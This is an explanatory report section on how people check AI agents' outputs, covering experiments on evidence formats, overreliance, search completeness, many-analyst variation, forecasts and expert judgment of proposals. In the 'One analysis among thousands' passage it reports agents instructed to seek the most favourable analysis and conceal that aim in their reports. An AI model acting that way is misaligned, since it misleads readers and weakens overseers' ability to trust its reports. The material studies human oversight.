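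## How much time people save, and whether they catch more errors

Only a few experiments have measured whether a checkable format saves people time or helps them catch more errors. Most found that it saved a little time. The evidence that it helps people catch more errors is weaker, and in several studies people became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate.

### Live pages instead of links

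Suppose a user asks a web agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and it replies with an address. A link to the listings site often opens the default page, so the user has to re-enter the location, student filter and sort order. The *HANSEL* interface reopens each page the answer depends on as the agent left it and highlights the relevant parts. In one such case, the highlighted location was Highland Park, a different city. The user can change it to "Detroit" on the same page, keep the other settings, and read off the right answer.

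The interface also lets the user skip most of the agent's log. Two researchers reviewed 96 logs and found that only a quarter of the steps and 42% of the pages visited were needed to judge the answer. An AI model selects these pages for the user. It found 86% of the pages the researchers had marked, and 80% of its selections were right.

In the user study, 14 people each checked an agent's answers to eight web tasks. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants used the new interface for half of the tasks and an ordinary chat answer with source links for the rest. Both versions included the full log. Participants had five minutes per task and had to submit the correct answer, not just spot errors.

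On tasks they got right, participants took 130.4 seconds on average with the live pages and 167.7 seconds with the ordinary answer, a saving of 22%. The saving was almost the same when the researchers included failed tasks. Screen recordings show that participants with the ordinary answer left the interface in 40 of the 42 tasks they got right, often to spend time repeating the agent's search in their own browser. With the live pages, they left the interface in half of the tasks they got right.

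Participants got 46 of 56 tasks right with the live pages (82.1%) and 42 of 56 without them (75.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. They corrected 19 of the agent's 28 wrong answers with the live pages and 17 of 28 without. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether those steps were right.

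### Requirements and assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web agent that lists its steps beside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results for that task were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right figure.

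The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary described the result in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the task's requirements and ticked off those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family wanted no guests on its museum membership. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the citations and 15 with the specification. Participants also took the longest with the specification, at 525 seconds per task on average, compared with about 390 for the other two.

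Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain these differences. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached a specification to the full log. Each requirement was marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked to highlighted evidence. Participants checked four answers with this version and four with the plain log. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

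The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction for sample size. When participants caught an error, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the specification and 270.8 with the plain log. The difference of −41.2 seconds, divided by a standard deviation of 61.7, is −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whether positive or negative.

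| Measure | Plain log | With specification | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Three of the four intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on time or accuracy. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected when they had only the plain log.

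Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks in the specification may have contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the specification by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a check mark even when the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A mark based on an independent check would be safer.

The study may also understate the value of listing assumptions. Participants said the list would be more useful in daily life than in a test where each question had one accepted answer. For example, the aquarium's prices vary by day, and three people in the first study each wanted a different calculation. A user who sees which calculation the agent chose can ask for another.

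### Six formats compared

*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an AI answer on the web page, including on maps and images. Each of 92 students checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had the highlights and references for only four of the eight. With them, accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and the average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. The separate times for right and wrong answers average 79 seconds without the highlights and references and 74 with them, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figures, but the saving is about the same.

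The table compares these results with those for three formats from earlier sections: quotations, SymGen's links from numbers to data fields, and DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints with an auditor.

| Format | Comparison | People | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live evidence pages (*HANSEL*) | Answer with source links | 14 | 168 to 130 s on correct tasks (−22%) | 75% to 82%, possibly chance |
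| Requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Plain log | 12 | 233 to 221 s (−5%) | 73% to 77%, possibly chance |
| Highlights on the page (Nguyen and colleagues) | No highlights or references | 92 | 73 to 67 s (−8%) | 65% to 77% |
| Quotations (Worledge and colleagues) | Paraphrases of the same passages | 31 | At least 29% less per sentence | Error catching not tested |
| Numbers linked to data (SymGen) | Same text without links | 60 | 2.50 to 1.98 min (about −20%) | No improvement |
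| Checkpoints and an auditor (Queen and colleagues) | Paper and code | 8 | Fixed at one hour | 0.25 to 3.50 of 36 planted errors per person |

An average of these savings would be meaningless, partly because each saving depends on what it is compared with. For example, the saving from quotations rises to as much as 67% compared with answers whose citations a program added afterwards. People in the *HANSEL* baseline had links and a full log, whereas 15% of participants in Nguyen's baseline said they could not confirm what the agent had done, so any visible evidence would probably have helped them.

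The two methods also saved time on different answers. With Nguyen and colleagues' highlights, people checked right answers 11 seconds faster and wrong ones no faster. With the specification, they caught errors 41 seconds faster but took about as long to accept right answers as without it. Half of the answers in both studies were wrong, far more than most users would tolerate from an agent. If nine answers in ten were right, then by the same figures the highlights would save about ten seconds per answer and the specification would save nothing.

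### Speed, accuracy and confidence

Catching more errors can be worth far more than saving a minute of review. In the earlier cost example, where an accepted error costs $2,000, a format that raised the detection rate by ten percentage points would save $17 per answer. Saving 40 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour would be worth 67 cents.

The smaller studies could not reliably have detected an improvement of that size. By the usual sample-size formula, a study needs about 350 wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share that people catch. The *HANSEL* study had 28, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24, so their results don't show that such formats leave accuracy unchanged.

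In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants' accuracy on wrong answers rose from 60% to 70%, with about 184 wrong answers per condition. The gain across right and wrong answers together was statistically significant. This is the best evidence that a format can improve accuracy as well as speed, although the weak baseline made improvement easier.

Higher confidence is useful only if people are right more often. A user who has missed an error but feels unsure may look again or ask a colleague. If the format of the agent's work has made her confident, she will probably use the wrong answer. This problem doesn't show up in average confidence, so researchers should also report how confident people were when they missed an error.

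### Why people skip a check

Participants in these studies knew their job was to check, but people at work decide for themselves whether to check. One participant in the aquarium task noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accept an AI system's wrong answers just as often when it explains them. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. For example, when a question is about a short text, reading the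 explanation of the answer can take as much effort as reading the text.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them reachable. A simulated AI system named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. In some versions it also highlighted its path to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

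In mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes 50 squares wide, which are hard to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. This broadly fits the theory, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in the mazes 25 squares wide.

Another experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". In the medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the highlights, and the directions did no better than no explanation. Both versions contained the same path, but following the directions square by square took much more effort. Similarly, an agent's log can contain all the evidence a reader needs but still not help them catch errors, because it takes too much effort to follow.

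In a third version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. This result has limited use for agents, because a system that can mark its own error could also correct it. The closest practical equivalent is a separate program that flags failed checks, such as a total that doesn't match the bank's figure.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, they could trade part of their reward for an explanation. They gave up more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

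These experiments strongly suggest that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but real explanations are rarely as good as the ones in the mazes. The simulated system always showed its true path, and a path through a wall is obviously wrong. The stakes were also low. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to imperfect explanations, high-stakes decisions or tasks without one correct answer.

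### Explanations that settle the question

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI system's answer. An explanation that is easy to read, or that accurately describes how the system reached its answer, may not do this.

For example, a system might wrongly classify a film review as positive and highlight the sentences that influenced it, including praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights would accept the mistake. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm.

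Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experiments to see whether people working with an AI system that explained its answers did better than either did alone. In 21 experiments, people working with the system did not do better, and Fok and Weld judge that none of the explanations let people verify the answers. In five others, including the maze study, people did better and the explanations allowed verification. In the remaining three, people did better even when they saw only the system's answers and confidence scores.

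The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Explanations can also be hard to classify. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld classified them differently because people could question the system in one but only read its argument in the other. Doing better than both the person alone and the system alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could help people catch more errors without meeting it.

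This argument is useful for deciding what evidence an agent should show. Suppose a maze has three reachable exits and an agent recommends one as the nearest. Drawing the route to that exit shows that it can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would let a person compare them. Finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit is a similar problem. To check the agent's choice, a person needs a list of all student apartments there sorted by price, because the page for the chosen apartment confirms only that apartment's price.

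The two accounts of overreliance are compatible. Fok and Weld focus on why some explanations can't help even a careful reader. Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on why people may ignore an explanation that could help them, and their result on pay suggests that a better format is only one way to get people to check.

The 2026 studies did not directly test either account, but most of their results fit. People did worst with the flowchart, which described the agent's process, and Nguyen and colleagues' participants did better when they could see the evidence on the page. However, participants in the *HANSEL* study who could inspect the live pages still failed to correct 9 of 28 wrong answers.

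### Long reports, habits and unobserved work

None of the studies in the table measured how people check long deliverables in ordinary work. Nguyen's participants had three minutes per answer, and those in the two other web-agent studies had about five. Only Queen and colleagues gave people a whole paper, and even the participants who had an auditor missed most of the planted errors. It is unclear whether a 20% saving on a short answer would apply to a 50-page report, where a reader has to decide what to check as well as how.

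The effects of repeated use are also unknown, because the studies recorded single sessions. Users might save more time with practice, since participants found the specification interface hard to learn. But they might also check less as they get used to the answers being right. If one answer in 20 is wrong and a user receives one answer a day, she will see about one error a month, and she may stop opening the evidence long before the next one.

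People probably also check more carefully when someone is watching. A researcher was present throughout each *HANSEL* session and had asked for correct answers. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study expected to check only some of the requirements in practice, but still liked having them all there. A company could study how carefully employees check in everyday work by logging how often they open the evidence and planting a few known errors in low-stakes work.

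The studies also did not compare the time saved with the effort of producing the format. Researchers spent time on the specifications, and automatic methods make mistakes. When Nguyen and colleagues tested their extension's AI model, 70% of the evidence it selected was right on single-page tasks and 47% on multi-step tasks. A user who follows a wrong highlight loses time and may miss the real evidence.

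Producing evidence for every answer is also wasteful if people check only some of the answers. If a user checks one answer in ten, saving 37 seconds per check averages less than four seconds per answer. An agent can avoid much of this work by keeping its log and preparing the evidence only when the user asks for it. The *HANSEL* interface already works from saved logs, so it could do this. But the user would then have to wait, and even a short wait might lead her to skip the check.

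## Results that resist cheap checking

A buyer asks an agent whether any other supplier can deliver a certain valve within ten days for under $40, and the agent answers that none can. Finding one such supplier would refute this, but the buyer can't confirm it by checking a quotation, running a script or adding up a total, because the claim covers suppliers the agent did not find.

Other kinds of result also lack a short certificate, for different reasons.

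| Result | Example | Why no short certificate exists |
|---|---|---|
| Absence or completeness | "No other supplier meets the terms" | The missing evidence is whatever the agent didn't find |
| Choice of method | "The new price raised sales" | Another sound method might give a different answer |
| Forecast | "Demand will grow 8% next year" | The facts that would settle it don't exist yet |
| Judgment of quality | "This is the stronger proposal" | Experts disagree about the right answer |
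| Long expert opinion | A fifty-page medical report | It rests on many facts and inferences, and the reader has to follow them all |

### Estimating what a search missed

If the buyer wants a list of every supplier that meets the terms, capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how many are missing. Suppose one search finds 40 suppliers and another finds 35, with 28 in common. The second search found 28 of the first one's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the suppliers, its 35 are 70% of the total, and 50 exist. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 35 / 28.

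Together the searches found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 suppliers, so about three are missing. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to about 54 through chance alone.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, so that a supplier found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two runs of the same model tend to violate this assumption, because they write similar queries and open the same highly ranked pages. Suppose there are 80 suppliers. Thirty are well known, and each run has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other 50 have poor websites, and each run has a 20% chance of finding each one. On average, each run finds 37 suppliers, with about 26 in common, and the formula estimates a total of about 52. Together the runs find about 48, so the buyer would think she had 92% of the suppliers when she had 60%.

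A second search by a different route, such as from a trade register or from the bids the company received in earlier years, gives a better estimate. But if one search covers Germany and the other covers Italy, the overlap will be tiny and the estimate far too high. The buyer also needs to match company names carefully. If the buyer misses two of the 28 shared suppliers because they trade under other names, the estimate rises from 50 to 54.

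The buyer can use her own knowledge as the second search. Before delegating, she writes down ten suppliers that she knows meet the terms, and doesn't show the agent the list. If the agent finds eight of them, it has probably found about 80% of all the suppliers that meet the terms. If it finds all ten, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 26% of suppliers like those. But the suppliers she knows are probably the easiest to find, so the agent may have missed a larger share overall than these figures suggest.

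A user can test an agent's search of a set of files by planting items for it to find. A lawyer who wants every contract with a certain clause could add ten invented contracts containing it to a copy of the folder and see how many the agent finds. She can word the clause as obscurely as she likes, but it may appear in real contracts in forms that don't occur to her.

The agent should also publish a record of its search, listing the sources, exact queries, languages and dates. The buyer can then replace "no other supplier meets the terms" with a narrower claim, such as "none of the 212 firms in these two registers meets the terms". She may also notice a gap, such as the lack of any search in German, though she won't know from the record what a German search would have found. If a regulator keeps a complete list of licensed suppliers, the problem mostly disappears, because the agent can give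 a reason for rejecting each firm on the list.

### One analysis among thousands

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how much an agent's conclusion depends on its choice of method. They had agents test three hypotheses, each on a fixed dataset:

- Soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin.
- Programmers take longer to finish tasks when they use AI.
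- People who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

In one study, 29 teams of human researchers analyzed the same data. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they were measuring different things. Each then decided how to clean the data, which other variables to control for and which statistical model to use, and delivered code, a report and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

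The researchers used four models and five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one told the agent to expect the hypothesis to be false, and one told it to expect the opposite. The other two told it to search for the analysis that most favored the hypothesis, and the more extreme one also told it not to mention the purpose of the exercise in its report.

An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). Even the runs that passed often reached opposite conclusions. On TV news, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many variables to control for, how to calculate the margin of error, and whether to combine data from several elections.

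The instructions also had a large effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most extreme instructions than under the skeptical ones. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the extreme instructions and 21% under the skeptical ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely telling the agent to expect a true or a false hypothesis made only a modest difference.

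A reader who received only one of the approved analyses could have rerun its code and obtained the reported numbers, but would not have learned that other approved analyses of the same data reached the opposite conclusion. The reader also might not have learned that someone had asked for this conclusion, so Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

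The obvious remedy is to run the alternative analyses, which agents can do with little effort. If 30% of sound analyses go against a conclusion, five independent runs have an 83% chance of including at least one that does, and ten have a 97% chance. The user should start the runs herself and keep all the results, because reporting only the most favorable of ten analyses makes the problem worse.

Extra runs can also test a published method. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the choices the team had not documented mattered little.

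A spread of results shows that the method matters, but not which method is right. A majority vote would be risky because models may share blind spots from their training. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the method, preferably before seeing the results. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones would probably fail the audit less often, but they would still have to choose among defensible methods, as the 29 human teams did.

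### Forecasts

A reader can check a forecast's inputs and arithmetic, and can change an assumption to see how much the forecast changes, but she can't check whether demand will grow 8% next year until the year is over. Even then, one result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

A track record is better evidence than a single outcome, but it takes a long time to build. Suppose an agent gives many events a 70% chance, but only 60% of them happen. By the usual sample-size formula, a user needs about 170 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. An agent that forecasts daily deliveries reaches that number in about six months, but one that forecasts a single company's annual sales would take about 170 years.

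Testing the agent on past events is faster, but the model may already know what happened. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled published findings from their training data instead of analyzing the data they were given. Using recent events reduces this risk. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write research proposals from the scientific literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals drew on the communities' tasks and methods but rarely included the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue.

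### Judging which proposal is better

Waiting may not settle judgments of quality either, because experts can disagree about what counts as good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They first had to find proposals on which the researchers agreed, which was difficult.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Scoring and discussion together took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal.

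Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. For those, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, it reached 68%.

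The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each chosen because one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the first researcher's choice 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals, so the estimate compares scores that may come from two different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

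The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and almost all the others were within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models, but it does show that none of them can yet replace an expert reviewer on this task.

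Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A user who asks a model to compare two drafts should therefore ask again with the order reversed and ignore any preference that changes. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Claude Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

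Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. Clearer writing and a list of related studies could prevent many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An agent can help with those by stating its expectations and weights so that readers can see where they disagree, but it can't show that its own are right.

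A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Ten minutes is a short time to judge a research project that might take months, but many managers give an agent's proposal even less.

Polished writing can mislead a hurried reader. In *IdeaTaste*, experts compared AI proposals with published human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell behind least in presentation and most in expected success, so a reader who judges them by how professional they look can underestimate their other weaknesses.

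### Scored tasks and open-ended tasks

Models do much better at research judgment when they can check their answers by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate agent with fixed abilities ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' score with less than half their computing time for experiments and at about a thirtieth of their cost per run. The efficiency estimate is rough, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency.

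*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When the researchers had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

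These results are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Measuring growth would take repeated tests of both kinds of task. Part of the gap may also come from the measurements, since a mathematics problem has one right answer, whereas the experts in *TASTE* agreed only 77% of the time even on pairs chosen to be clear. Because of the gap, an agent's excellent results on scored tasks give a user only weak evidence about the quality of its strategy memo, which is also much harder to check.

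### Checking changes and facts instead of whole documents

Husain describes a tool that wrote complete physical education lesson plans after a teacher entered the grade, the length of the class, the available equipment and whether the class would meet indoors. When the tool's founder asked how to evaluate the plans, Husain asked what teachers care about. He concluded that the fastest way for a teacher to trust a plan is to see that a similar teacher already uses it.

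His redesigned tool starts from a vetted plan that schools are using. It shows who uses the plan and lists each change with the reason for it. The teacher reviews a few edits instead of judging the whole plan. The same approach works for contracts, policies and other documents that closely resemble earlier ones.

A list of changes doesn't show what should have changed but didn't. If the original plan was for a sports field and the new class is in a small gym, the tool might replace the main game but leave a sprinting warm-up that is unsafe near a wall. The teacher should therefore identify how her constraints differ from the original's and look for unchanged parts that those differences affect. A program should produce the list of changes by comparing the two files, because an agent that describes its own edits may leave some out.

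Husain's other example is a tool that read an injured worker's medical records and wrote an expert opinion, often fifty pages or longer. The doctor who signs such a report is accountable for it and has to check its facts and inferences against the records. Husain notes that this can take as long as writing the report from scratch.

He advised the founder to have the doctor check the facts before the tool writes the report. The tool extracts the relevant facts, links each to its page in the records, and flags contradictions between examinations and gaps in the records. The doctor confirms the facts, resolves the contradictions and fills the gaps, so she can catch errors before they spread through fifty pages. The tool then assembles the report from what she has approved.

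This order of work makes the facts easier to check, but the doctor still has to judge what they mean. Confirming a fall in March and back pain in June doesn't establish that the fall caused the pain. The tool may also have missed a page that mentions back pain before March, so she should read a few of the pages it extracted nothing from. The final report should keep the links to the records. Husain presents both redesigns as sketches and doesn't measure how much time they save.

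### When doing the work oneself is cheaper

Sometimes these remedies don't reduce the cost of checking enough. Suppose a doctor charges $200 an hour and needs eight hours to write a report, or six to check one that an agent wrote. Four in ten of the agent's reports contain a serious error. She catches 70% of these errors and spends $800 fixing each one, and each one she misses costs $5,000. She makes such an error in 5% of the reports she writes herself.

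| Choice | Doctor's time | Fixing errors | Missed errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report herself | $1,600 | none | $250 | $1,850 |
| Check a finished report | $1,200 | $224 | $600 | $2,024 |
| Confirm the facts first, in three hours | $600 | $224 | $600 | $1,424 |

Checking the finished report saves two hours but costs $174 more overall. Confirming the facts first makes delegation worthwhile again, if it halves the checking time and she catches as many errors as before.

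Such cases are probably uncommon in everyday office work. In *GDPval*, review took about a quarter as long as the task. Doing the work oneself makes the most sense when a proper check requires reading all the same sources, when an error would have very serious consequences, or when the user needs the knowledge anyway. A doctor who may have to defend her opinion at a hearing has to know the records well, so she would still need to read them if she delegated the report.

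She can still use the agent as a reviewer. After writing the report, she can ask it to find statements that conflict with the records and to cite the page for each. She can check each objection in about a minute, and if the agent finds nothing, she still has a report she wrote from the records herself.

A user who isn't sure whether it's faster to do the work herself or to check the agent's can time both on a small part of the job. If she takes 70 minutes to write ten pages and 60 minutes to check ten of the agent's, delegating saves her one minute a page, minus any time she spends fixing errors.
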